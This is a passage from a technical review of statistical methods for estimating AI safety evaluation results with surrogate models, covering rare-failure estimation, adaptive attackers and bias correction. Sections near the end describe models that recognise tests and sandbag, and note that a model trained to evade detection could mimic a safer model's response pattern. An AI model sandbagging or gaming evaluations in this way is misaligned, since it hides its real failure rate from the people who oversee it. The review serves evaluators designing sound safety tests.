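One possible remedy is to choose test items that cover the benchmark more evenly, as Anchor Points does. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, a weighted average of scores on those items did no better than random items when the models were split at random, and was a point worse when the target models were stronger. It avoided the large errors of the regression methods. *Random Is Almost Enough* (2026) also found little benefit from careful selection on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. Across sample sizes from 2% to 50% of the benchmark, the average error was 3.9 points for random items, 5.0 for Anchor Points and 3.3 for tinyBenchmarks.

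Another remedy is to use source models that resemble the target, as ProEval does. This is easiest when the target is a modified version of a model with full results. It is less promising for the first model of a new generation, which may not closely resemble any source model. Even a fine-tuned model can be a poor match for its predecessor if the fine-tuning was meant to change its safety behaviour.

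A larger pool of source models makes a close match more likely. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026) uses such a pool to compare what models answer as well as whether they pass. Its method, the Data Kernel Perspective Space (DKPS), converts each response into a list of numbers, so that similar responses get similar numbers. It then places the models on an eight-dimensional map, where models that respond alike are close together, and fits a linear regression from a model's position to its benchmark score.

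The test of DKPS used 93 to 95 models on four benchmarks and held out one model family at a time. The table gives the average error in percentage points for the plain sample and for DKPS.

| Benchmark | Plain, 4 items | DKPS, 4 items | Plain, 64 items | DKPS, 64 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reasoning | 19.6 | 6.8 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Medical questions | 17.7 | 9.7 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Translation | 7.5 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
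| Mathematics | 16.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 | 7.0 |

The gains were large with four items but small with 64, and with 64 the plain sample did better on mathematics. The error also depended on the pool of source models. With only 20 chosen at random, a version combining DKPS with the plain sample had a median error of 12.7 points on mathematics and a worst-case error of 42.7.

Helm, Johnson and Priebe also prove that a nearest-neighbour version of the method beats the plain sample if there are enough source models. The proof assumes that a large enough pool will contain models arbitrarily close to the target, which is doubtful for a model unlike any before it. They acknowledge that nearest-neighbour predictions can't exceed the best source model's score, but argue that most users are testing ordinary models or checking that a modification has done no harm. Their tests held out one model family, which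 left rival models of similar strength among the sources, and they did not test the method on targets stronger than every source model.

The follow-up by Helm, Ghosh and colleagues works even when models have answered different items. When it predicted scores on tasks that the target hadn't run, increasing the pool from 10 models to 93 reduced the average error from 12.0 to 10.0 points. Its theory assumes that the target comes from the same distribution as the source models, so adding more old models doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for a new kind of model.

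### Warning signs to compute before trusting a prediction

An evaluator who has run 50 random items on a new model can make several checks without running more. The simplest is to compare the model's pass rate with the source models' pass rates on the same items. If it is higher than the best or lower than the worst of them, the surrogate is extrapolating.

A large gap between the prediction and the plain pass rate is another warning. When the pass rate is near 80%, a gap of more than about 11 points (two standard errors) needs an explanation. In the invented example where the model complied with requests that every source model refused, the expected gap was 20 points.

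The evaluator can also look for surprising results, such as items that the new model fails and at least 90% of the source models pass. To judge how many are too many, the evaluator can treat each source model in turn as if it were new and count its surprising results. If the new model has more than almost all of the source models, the patterns from the source models don't fit it. The evaluator can use the similarity measure in the same way, though an estimate from 50 items is noisy. For one pair of models in the earlier example, the standard error would be about 0.15.

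Another check is to fit two or three different surrogates and compare their predictions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* uses disagreement between predictions, together with features of the benchmark and the model, to estimate how reliable a prediction is. Disagreement is stronger evidence that a prediction is unreliable than agreement is that it is reliable, because surrogates fitted to the same source models can make the same mistake.

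Before testing the new model, the evaluator can repeat Zhang and colleagues' experiment on the source models by fitting to the weakest half and predicting the strongest. For safety, fitting to the safest half and predicting the least safe is more useful. If the plain sample is more accurate, the evaluator should use it for any target that might fall outside the source models' range.

When the new model will run in an old system, the evaluator can test it on about ten configurations from across the old ranking and check whether they stay in the same order. Ten are enough to detect that the old ranking no longer holds at all, but too few to confirm that the old and new rankings match closely, since a measured rank correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.9.

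All these checks can miss a failure that affects few items. For example, a new model might comply with a kind of request that every source model refused. If such requests make up 2% of the benchmark, a random sample of 50 items has a 36% chance of containing none of them.

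## Rare failures, adaptive attackers and models that behave differently under test

A surrogate learns from the failures that occur during testing. Some serious failures don't occur then, because they are too rare, because attackers find new methods after release, or because the model is more cautious when it recognises a test.

### What zero failures can show

By the same calculation as for the 24 test configurations, a configuration with no successes in 500 independent prompts could still have a true attack success rate as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 6,000 of a million similar attempts would succeed. The upper limit after m runs without a failure is roughly 3/m, so showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million such runs, which is 50 times the whole budget in the invented example.

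Suppose all 120 queries in that example return zero. A least-squares surrogate will then predict zero for all 1,024 configurations, and its error on the 24 test configurations will also be zero, even though it gives no information about where failures lie. A configuration with a true failure rate of 0.3% has a 22% chance of producing no failures on 500 prompts, and one with a rate of 0.003% has a 98.5% chance, so two configurations whose failure rates differ a hundredfold can both return zero.

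Training a model to recognise near-failures doesn't avoid the problem. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a one-in-a-million failure appears only about once in a million ordinary runs, which leaves almost nothing to learn from. Running a new model on past conversations, the pre-release check described earlier, also becomes imprecise for very rare behaviours, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026).

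Failures can also be rare among a model's answers to a single prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models, without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, 0.3% to 16.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer, depending on the model. With 10,000 answers per request, 17.9% to 99.5% produced at least one. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B both had a rate of 1.6% with one answer per request, but their rates with 10,000 answers were 74.0% and 63.9%.

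### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Counting failures in this way took more than three million answers per model. *Importance sampling* needs fewer. The evaluator samples from a modified model that fails more often, then weights each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it:

(1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ)

Here p and q are the probabilities of answer xᵢ under the original and modified models, and h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 runs, and the modified one gives each of those answers 1,000 times as often, so that it gives a harmful answer once in ten runs. A sample of 1,000 from the modified model will contain about 100 harmful answers, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimate is 100 × 0.001/1,000, or one in 10,000. The original model would need about a million runs to produce 100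 harmful answers.

The estimate is usually too low if the modified model rarely gives some kind of harmful answer that the original gives. Most samples will miss that kind, and the occasional sample that includes it will have a huge weight.

Angell and colleagues made their modified models by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, which requires access to its weights. They used 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. However, the comparison left out requests that produced no harmful answer in the 10,000 ordinary samples, so it doesn't test the method on the rarest failures.

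Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, with probabilities as low as one in a billion, by changing the model's weights instead. For events rarer than one in ten million on GPT-2, a small and old model, 128 samples per estimate gave a 95th-percentile error that averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 16). They could measure this error because the events' probabilities were known independently. Many of the events were appearances of particular tokens, so the accuracy for real safety failures could differ.

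### Extrapolating along a path between two models

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), also start from a less safe version of the model. A rollout is one complete model run. They mix the two models' logits, the raw scores that each gives to every possible next token:

logits(α) = α × original + (1 − α) × unsafe

At α = 0 this is the unsafe model, and at α = 1 it is the original. The method assumes that once the rate of harmful answers is below 50%, its logarithm falls linearly as α rises. If the rate is 10% at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.8, extending the line gives 0.1% for the original model.

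The evaluator first moves from α = 0.95 towards 0 in steps of 0.05, with ten runs per step, until at least half the answers are harmful. The evaluator then moves back towards α = 1, with 13 to 100 runs per step, and stops at the first step with no harmful answers. Finally, the evaluator fits a line to the logarithms of the measured rates and extends it to α = 1.

Pernice and Aranguri tried this with Qwen 3 4B on 200 HarmBench requests. They kept the requests that produced no harmful answer in 100 runs, then tested how well the method could identify which of these produced at least one harmful answer in 100,000 runs. Ordinary sampling needed up to 30 times as many runs to reach the same AUC.

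The AUC depends only on the order of the requests, so it would be the same if every estimated rate were 100 times too high. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to finding the riskier requests, and may not hold for estimating a rate to compare with a safety limit. The fit may also overstate low rates because it leaves out steps with no harmful answers, so with 100 runs per step, the lowest measured rate it can include is 1%.

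The method also did better than importance sampling in this test, but the importance sampling drew directly from the unsafe model, whereas Angell and colleagues tuned their modified models to reduce the error. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying the method to whole red-teaming pipelines, but they tested it on only one model and acknowledge that the straight-line relationship may not hold elsewhere.

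### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts how dangerous the worst prompt will be when a model receives far more prompts than the evaluator tested. The method starts with the probability that each prompt produces a particular harmful output. These probabilities differ between prompts even when every sampled answer is safe, so the evaluation can help predict failures that haven't happened yet.

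They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a higher score. For the highest scores, they assume that

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. Setting S to 1/n gives the forecast for the worst of n prompts:

ψ = −(ln n + b)/a

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1%. The base-ten logarithm of the probability moves a third of the way to zero, from −3 to −2, when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If each further tenfold increase has the same effect, the next two values are −1.33 and −0.89, which gives a forecast of about 13% for the worst of 100,000 prompts.

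The main test used generated requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

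The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumes scores are normally distributed. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score such estimates that can penalise underestimates and overestimates differently.

In most of these tests, the method forecast the probability of one fixed sentence, which a single pass through the model can compute, but real harmful answers can take many forms. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method was correct in 75% of cases when predicting when the worst prompt's probability would exceed 50%.

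Many small risks can add up to a large one, so they matter as well as the worst prompt. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 0.001% chance of a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one.

An independent test on real user prompts had worse results. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) used toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

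The method assumes that the relationship stays close to a straight line well beyond the tested prompts, and that the sample includes the most dangerous kinds of prompt. A kind that makes up one in 10,000 prompts has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, but will appear about ten times among 100,000.

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by fine-tuning the model so that its highest scores do follow a line. On the WildChat prompts, a version of the method designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about three. They warn that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of risk, and recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training.

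### Bounds on the time to an unsafe output

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict how many answers a model will give to a prompt before one is unsafe. If T is the number of the first unsafe answer, their method gives each new prompt a lower bound L that should hold for 90% of prompts. When answers are independent and each has a chance p of being unsafe,

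P(T ≥ L) = (1 − p)^(L−1)

With p at 0.1%, the largest bound that holds with 90% probability is 106 answers.

The evaluator fits a surrogate that predicts T from the text of the prompt, then adjusts its predictions using a separate set of calibration prompts. Before sampling begins, the evaluator sets a limit on the number of answers for each calibration prompt. The evaluator runs only a random selection of these prompts and weights the results to correct for the selection, as in active testing. Finally, the evaluator chooses the largest lower bounds on T that would be wrong for an estimated 10% or fewer of the prompts.

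The method assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. If they do, the calibration controls how often the bounds fail even when the surrogate is inaccurate, although the bounds are then less informative.

Davidov and colleagues tested it with Llama 3.2 1B on 99,442 sentence openings and about 30 million responses, which an automatic classifier labelled as toxic or not. The bounds held for close to 90% of test prompts at every budget. The theoretical guarantee is weaker because it subtracts a margin for the limited calibration data. That margin is about 15 percentage points at 90% confidence with about 20,000 calibration prompts, as in this test, and an average budget of a tenth of the maximum number of responses per prompt.

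The longest bounds in the test were below 2,400 answers. Even a bound of 2,400 corresponds to about a 0.004% chance of failure per answer, so using the method to show that a failure is as rare as one in a million would require far longer runs.

The 90% figure is also an average over all prompts. If 10% of prompts concern one dangerous subject, the bounds could fail on all of them and still meet the target. The guarantee also doesn't apply to a group chosen for its high bounds. The same selection problem affects the configuration with the lowest predicted attack success rate.

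### Attackers who respond to the defence

In Jones and colleagues' misuse tests, the attackers didn't change their requests in response to the model. A real attacker can see that a request has failed, change it and try again. The result from a fixed set of attacks therefore shows only how well the defence works against those attacks.

Schwarzer and Niekum measured how much this can matter in a constructed test where the model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts had wording optimised against that particular model. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while the 891 prompts representing deployment usually contained at least one, so the forecast was usually too low. When the sample came only from the mildest family of prompts and the deployment set from the others, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. The optimised prompts were fixed in advance, so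 the test didn't include live attackers, who could also adapt to later changes in the defence.

Rewording a request can change the result, even when the rewording isn't meant as an attack. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests 25 times while keeping its meaning. Rewording one request to Microsoft's Phi-4 raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

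An attacker can also concentrate on the type of attack that works best. Suppose the 500 prompts in the invented example contain 100 of each of five attack types, and against one configuration four types succeed 2% of the time and the fifth succeeds 22% of the time. The average is 6%, well under the 12% limit, but an attacker who finds the fifth type will succeed 22% of the time. Fitting a separate surrogate to each attack type and reporting the highest predicted rate would reveal this weakness, but not weaknesses to attack types missing from the set.

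A better evaluation gives skilled attackers the same amount of time against each configuration, lets them adapt, and records how many of their goals they achieve. Evaluators can fit a surrogate to these results too, but each query will cost more and the predictions will apply only to attackers of similar skill and effort. Configurations may rank differently than they did on fixed prompts. For example, a filter that recognises the wording of known attacks can score well on those prompts but do little against an attacker who rewrites them. If the budget allows only a few adaptive tests, the evaluator should run them on the configurations most likely to ship.

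### Models that recognise a test

Suppose a system gives harmful answers to 16% of attack prompts in ordinary use, but recognises half of the test prompts as tests and refuses all of those. The pipeline will return 8%, and a perfect surrogate will predict the same. Held-out results won't reveal the problem because they come from the same pipeline. If the limit is 12%, the system will pass on both the test result and the prediction, despite exceeding the limit in ordinary use.

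The bias can also affect comparisons between configurations. If one setting makes the test prompts look more artificial, the model may recognise them as tests more often. The surrogate will then predict that the setting improves safety, but the improvement will disappear after release.

A model is *sandbagging* when it deliberately behaves differently in a test to influence the result. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the fitted item response model from their benchmark study to look for sandbagging. They ran models on 196 HarmBench items with an instruction saying that the models were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The extra caution applied to every item (uniform), only to the model's weakest category of harm (targeted), or only when a trigger phrase appeared (triggered).

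Their response-pattern check starts from the log-likelihood of a model's results at its estimated ability:

l = Σ [xⱼ ln Pⱼ + (1 − xⱼ) ln(1 − Pⱼ)]

As before, xⱼ is the result on item j and Pⱼ is the predicted chance of a pass. Failing an item with a 95% predicted chance of a pass adds −3.0 to the total, while passing it adds −0.05. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones therefore gets an unusually low total. The check standardises this total and flags values below a cutoff that would also flag 10% of the 171 models that had run the items normally.

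| Sandbagging | Flagged by response pattern | Typical rise in estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 28 of 31 runs (90%) | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| Triggered | 29 of 30 runs (97%) | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| Uniform | 11 of 31 runs (35%) | 1.69 |

Uniform caution is harder to detect because the results look like those of a safer model. To detect it, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the model's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate. This check caught 84% of the uniformly cautious runs, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of runs of each type.

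These rates are uncertain because each type had only about 30 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the targeted rate would be about 74% to 98%. A false-positive rate of 10% would also produce many false alarms when sandbagging is rare. If one model in 50 sandbagged in a targeted way, only about 16% of the models that the response-pattern check flagged would be sandbagging.

The comparison with past ability works only if the earlier result is reliable. If the model has recognised every test since its release, the old estimate has the same bias as the new one. Safety training can also raise the estimate, so a flag after an update might reflect a real improvement.

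The experiments used models that followed an instruction to be cautious, and none had been trained to evade detection. A model trained to do so could match its extra refusals to the pattern of a safer model, so the detection rates in the table may not apply to it.

A model behind an API can also change without notice, which makes the surrogate outdated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for such changes by comparing new results with stored ones. On TruthfulQA, one model's results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of items, compared with 2.0% expected from resampling. However, the median model's results were inconsistent across repeated collections on 25% of TruthfulQA items, so an evaluator needs to measure each model's normal variation before concluding that the model has changed.

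### Which errors more queries can fix

In the example of the system that recognises half of the test prompts, 500 prompts give an interval of about 8% ± 2.4 points. Using 50,000 prompts narrows the interval to 8% ± 0.24 points but leaves it centred on 8%, when the rate in ordinary use is 16%.

| Source of error | Effect of more queries of the same kind | Different evaluation needed |
|---|---|---|
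| Measurement noise | Shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts | None |
| Too few configurations tested | Shrinks as the sample covers more combinations | None |
| Very rare failures | Falls slowly, with an upper limit of about 3/m after m clean runs | Importance sampling or extrapolation, if direct testing costs too much |
| Attacks missing from the prompt set | None | Tests by attackers who can adapt |
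| Test recognition | None | Tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use |
| Systematic errors by the judge | None | Human review of a sample of answers |

An evaluator can look for signs that a model recognises tests by putting the same harmful requests into two settings, one that looks like a benchmark and one copied from ordinary use. With 500 prompts in each, success rates of 8% and 16% would differ by about four standard errors. If the two rates are similar, the model may still have recognised both settings as tests.

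## Correcting surrogate estimates with real evaluations

A developer often wants a single average, such as a system's failure rate over a whole benchmark, but can run only some of the items. A surrogate can predict the remaining results, but any bias in its predictions carries over into the average. A random sample of real results can correct this bias because it shows how far off the predictions are on average. The sample can't correct errors in the evaluation pipeline, such as those that arise when a model recognises a test.

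### Adding the average error back

In a hypothetical example, a benchmark has 5,000 items and the evaluator runs 200 of them, chosen at random. The system fails 18, or 9%. The surrogate predicted a failure rate of 6% on those 200 items and 8% on the other 4,800, so its average prediction over the whole benchmark is 7.9%.

On the 200 items, the surrogate predicted 12 failures when there were 18. Each sampled item stands for 25 items in the benchmark, so a shortfall of 6 in the sample suggests a shortfall of about 150 overall. The surrogate predicted 396 failures across the whole benchmark. Adding 150 gives a corrected estimate of 546 failures, or 10.9% of items.

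The general formula comes from splitting the true failure rate into two parts:

(1/N) Σ yᵢ = (1/N) Σ f̂ᵢ + (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − f̂ᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if the system fails item i and 0 otherwise, and f̂ᵢ is the predicted chance of failure. The evaluator can compute the first part exactly, because the surrogate gives a prediction for every item. The second part is the surrogate's average error, which the n sampled items can estimate:

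θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f̂ᵢ + (1/n) Σ_sample (yᵢ − f̂ᵢ)

In the example this is 7.92 + (9 − 6), or 10.92%. If items have different chances πᵢ of being selected, the last term becomes (1/N) Σ_sample (yᵢ − f̂ᵢ)/πᵢ, so an item with a 4% chance has a weight of 25. Statisticians call this *augmented inverse propensity weighting*. The "propensity" is πᵢ, and the predictions "augment" an estimate that would otherwise use only the weighted results.

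It may seem odd that 10.9% is higher than both the sample's 9% and the surrogate's 7.9%. The surrogate's predictions suggest that the sample happened to contain easier items than the rest of the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues write the estimator in a form that makes this clearer, starting from the sample and adjusting for its makeup:

9 + 0.96 × (8 − 6) = 10.92

The factor 0.96 is the share of the benchmark that the evaluator didn't run. This bias-corrected method was the only one in the comparison that beat a plain random sample on stronger models.

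The evaluator can also use the gap between 6% and 8% to check whether the sample was random. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a gap of 2 points is less than two standard errors and could easily be chance. If their standard deviation is only 5 points, the gap is more than five standard errors, and the evaluator should suspect that the sample wasn't random.

### Prediction-powered inference and its conditions

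*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) generalized the same idea to compute confidence intervals for averages, quantiles and regression coefficients. The intervals are valid without any assumption about the prediction model, and better predictions make them narrower. For an average estimated from a random sample, the method is almost identical to augmented inverse propensity weighting. A common version averages the predictions only over the items that were not run through the real evaluation, which would give 8 + 3, or 11.0%, in the example.

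*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for the basic method. The measured items must come from the same population as the unmeasured ones, the surrogate must be fitted on separate data, and its inputs must be available for every item.

The first condition can fail even when the evaluator draws the sample correctly. If the judge refuses to score ten of the 200 answers because they are too harmful, the remaining 190 are no longer a random sample, and both the plain and corrected averages will be too low. The evaluator has to score those ten answers another way, such as by human review.

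The second condition matters because a surrogate usually fits its own training data too well. A flexible surrogate fitted to the 200 results might reproduce them all exactly, so its average error on them, and therefore the correction, would be zero. Song and colleagues found that using the same results for fitting and correction made the confidence intervals too narrow on a housing dataset. One solution is *cross-fitting*, which splits the results into groups, as in cross-validation, and measures the error on each group using a surrogate fitted to the others.

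Cross-fitting also avoids wasting queries. In the running example, suppose the evaluator wants the average attack success rate over all 1,024 configurations. With the figures used earlier, the 120 measured rates have a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so their plain average has a standard error of about 0.38 points. A surrogate fitted to 96 configurations and corrected with the other 24 has an error of 2.4 points per configuration. Its standard error is then 2.4/√24, or 0.49 points, which is worse than the plain average without a surrogate. Cross-fitting uses all 120 results for the correction and lowers the standard error to about 0.22 points.

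### How much precision a surrogate adds

The evaluator can also give the predictions a weight λ:

θ̂ = (sample average of y) + λ × (average prediction over all items − average prediction over the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the estimator above, and with λ = 0 it is the plain sample average. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, even if the predictions are biased. When the sample is a small part of the benchmark, the variance is about Var(y − λf̂)/n. The best weight is Cov(y, f̂)/Var(f̂), which gives

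(1 − ρ²) × Var(y)/n

where ρ is the correlation between predictions and results across items. The surrogate therefore makes each real result worth 1/(1 − ρ²) results. For 200 items and a failure rate of 9%, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Standard error | Equivalent plain sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 points | 200 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 points | 220 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 points | 267 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 points | 392 |
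| 0.9 | 0.9 points | 1,053 |

High correlations with single pass/fail results are hard to reach because whether the system fails on a particular run is partly random. If the items' chances of failure had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, even a surrogate that predicted each chance exactly would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with the results.

If a surrogate's predictions are uncorrelated with the real results, the best weight is zero and the estimate is the plain sample average. Giving the surrogate full weight instead raises the standard error, for example from 2.0 to 2.9 points if its predictions have a standard deviation of 30 points. In practice the evaluator has to estimate the best weight, which adds error. For normally distributed results, *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that estimating the weight from the same data always does worse than the plain average when the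 correlation is zero. When there is some correlation, the surrogate helps only above a minimum sample size.

### The factor-of-two limit for AI judges

An evaluator can use the same correction when an AI judge scores every answer and human experts score a small random sample. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, however many answers the judge scores.

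The proof applies when the expert and the judge both give pass/fail scores and the expert labels cover a uniform random sample. "No more accurate" means that the judge agrees with the expert on at least half of the answers, but on no more of them than the model gets right. Under these conditions, ρ² is at most 0.5 and 1/(1 − ρ²) is at most 2.

A judge can agree with experts on most answers and still provide no information. Suppose a model gives 900 safe answers and 100 unsafe ones. A judge that called every answer safe would reach 90% agreement with the experts. A judge that misses 50 unsafe answers and wrongly flags 50 safe ones also has 90% agreement, but its correlation with the experts is 0.44, so each expert label is worth 1.25 labels without the judge. The best possible judge with 90% agreement flags all 100 unsafe answers and 100 safe ones. Its correlation is 0.67, so each expert label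 is worth 1.8 labels without the judge.

Dorner and colleagues also computed the largest possible saving on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. With pass/fail scores, the saving was below a factor of two except when the strongest judges of the time scored Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The saving rose slightly when the judge gave a probability instead of a verdict. They extended the proof to probability scores for prediction-powered inference, though not for every unbiased method. They showed that a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could give a saving of up to a factor of four.

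The formula 1/(1 − ρ²) also applies to fitted surrogates, because its proof doesn't depend on where the proxy scores come from. The factor-of-two limit applies only if the surrogate is inaccurate enough to meet the same condition. For a system that fails 9% of items, the limit applies unless the surrogate predicts more than 91% of individual results correctly, the accuracy it would get by predicting "safe" every time. Exceeding that accuracy is difficult when failures are rare, so the limit will usually apply. If the system fails 40% of items, the limit would not apply to a surrogate with 80% accuracy.

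The limit doesn't apply to predictions of a configuration's attack success rate, because a rate isn't a pass/fail result. In the 1,024-configuration example, cross-fitting reduced the variance by a factor of about three. The limit also doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when sampling isn't uniform. However, Dorner and colleagues found that dividing the items into groups rarely raised the saving above a factor of two for the strongest models.

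A judge reduces only the need for expert labels, because it requires the model's answer to every item. A surrogate that predicts results from the items alone can also reduce the number of model runs.

### Guarantees that hold while results are still coming in

The usual 95% confidence interval assumes that the evaluator fixed the sample size in advance. An evaluator who checks the interval after every result, and stops as soon as it falls below the safety limit, has many chances to stop on a lucky run of results. The true rate will then lie outside the interval more than 5% of the time.

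*CELEUS* (2026) provides intervals that stay valid whenever the evaluator stops. For every possible value v of the benchmark's failure rate, the method keeps a score, called an *e-process*, that starts at 1 and tends to grow when the results disagree with v. The interval contains the values whose score has never reached 1/α. If v is the true rate, its score isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The chance that the interval ever excludes the true rate is therefore also at most α.

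Each new result enters the scores through a corrected estimate like the one above. At step t the estimate is

(1/N) × (results so far + predictions for the remaining items) + (yₜ − f̂ₜ)/(N qₜ)

where qₜ is the probability with which the method chose this item from those remaining. Dividing by qₜ keeps the estimate unbiased even though the method favours items where it expects the surrogate to be wrong.

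The guarantee doesn't require an accurate surrogate, but it does require the following:

- The results have known upper and lower limits, such as 0 and 1, and don't change during the evaluation.
- The evaluator computes all the surrogate's predictions before starting and never updates them.
- Each choice of item depends only on information already available, and every remaining item keeps a minimum chance of selection.
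- For claims beyond the benchmark, its items are independent random draws from the wider population, and the tested model was fixed before the draw.

Claims beyond the benchmark also need an extra margin, which is smaller for larger benchmarks and doesn't depend on how many items the evaluator runs. With the paper's settings, the margin is about ±0.6 points for the smallest of its three main datasets (68,221 items), ±2.1 points for a benchmark of 5,000 items, and ±6.6 points for one of 500.

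The main tests used MMLU and two sets of text-classification items. Llama 3 8B served as the surrogate for Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek 67B, Mixtral 8×7B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Llama 2 7B also served as a surrogate for Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek 67B. The table gives the median number of labels needed for a 95% interval 5 points wide. The baseline samples at random without a surrogate and gives the same kind of guarantee.

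| Dataset | Baseline | CELEUS without surrogate | Full CELEUS | Saving over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 | 54% |
| MMLU | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 | 60% |
| News topics | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 | 62% |

Much of the saving comes from a better way of building the interval. The surrogate and the guided choice of items together account for a further 18% to 37%, although the paper's introduction gives 10% to 23%. In a separate simulation, the intervals missed the true value 2.1% of the time. Cer-Eval, an earlier method that regroups the items as results come in, missed it 16.1% of the time despite a nominal rate of 5%.

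Being able to stop at any time requires a larger sample. If the evaluator fixes the sample size in advance, a plain random sample of about 1,540 items gives an interval 5 points wide by the usual approximation, even in the worst case of a 50% failure rate. A stricter formula that uses no approximation requires about 2,950. Both numbers are below every figure in the table, so CELEUS makes sense only for an evaluator who needs to decide during sampling when to stop.

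These savings are also in labels only, because in the main tests the method chose items by comparing the two models' outputs on the whole pool, so the target model had already answered every item. *CELEUS* also describes a safety test in which the choice depended only on the surrogate's outputs. Qwen 2.5 72B continued prompts from a pool of 99,442, and a classifier scored the continuations for toxicity. The surrogate score was the toxicity of a 7-billion-parameter model's continuation of the same prompt. The method needed 529 evaluations, 29% fewer than the baseline's 746. The researchers chose one of its settings after seeing which value worked best on the same prompts, so the saving may be somewhat overstated. Saving 217 runs of the large model also took 99,442 runs of the small one, which is worthwhile only if those outputs already exist.

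### Accepting some predictions and checking the rest

For decisions about individual configurations, which need more than a corrected average, an evaluator can accept the surrogate's prediction where the estimated risk of error is low and run the pipeline on the rest. In the 1,024-configuration example, the surrogate's error has a standard deviation of 2 points and the safety limit is 12%. A simple rule is to leave a margin of 3.3 points on each side of the limit, which should cover 95% of errors in one direction. The evaluator then accepts a configuration as safe if the prediction is below 8.7%, rejects it if the prediction is above 15.3%, and runs the pipeline on everything in between. If the true rates average 25% with a standard deviation of 4 points, as in the earlier calculation, only about 15 configurations need a real run.

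The rejections are fairly reliable, but the acceptances are much riskier. Very low predictions are often underestimates. In this example, a configuration with a prediction of 8.7% has an expected true rate of about 12%. Around half of the configurations at that cutoff would break the limit, although the rule was meant to allow only 5%. To bring that share down to 5%, the evaluator would have to lower the cutoff to about 5.1%, and the surrogate would then accept almost nothing.

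The evaluator therefore has to measure the error rate among the accepted cases. A filter meant to detect unreliable predictions, like the one for the email-security surrogate, needs the same check.

A random audit of the accepted cases provides this check and can also correct the overall average. Suppose the surrogate classifies 4,000 of 5,000 items as low-risk, with a predicted failure rate of 1%, and the other 1,000 as uncertain. The evaluator runs all the uncertain items and finds 300 failures. Adding the 40 failures predicted among the low-risk items gives an overall rate of 6.8%. The evaluator then runs a random 200 of the low-risk items and finds eight failures, where the surrogate predicted two. Each audited item represents 20 low-risk items, so the six extra failures add 120 to the estimate, and the corrected rate is 460 out of 5,000, or 9.2%.

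This estimate has a standard error of 1.1 points. Spreading the same 1,200 runs at random over the benchmark would reduce it to 0.7, so selective acceptance is a poor choice if only the average matters. It is more useful when the evaluator needs a result for each uncertain item, for example to find out which attacks succeed.

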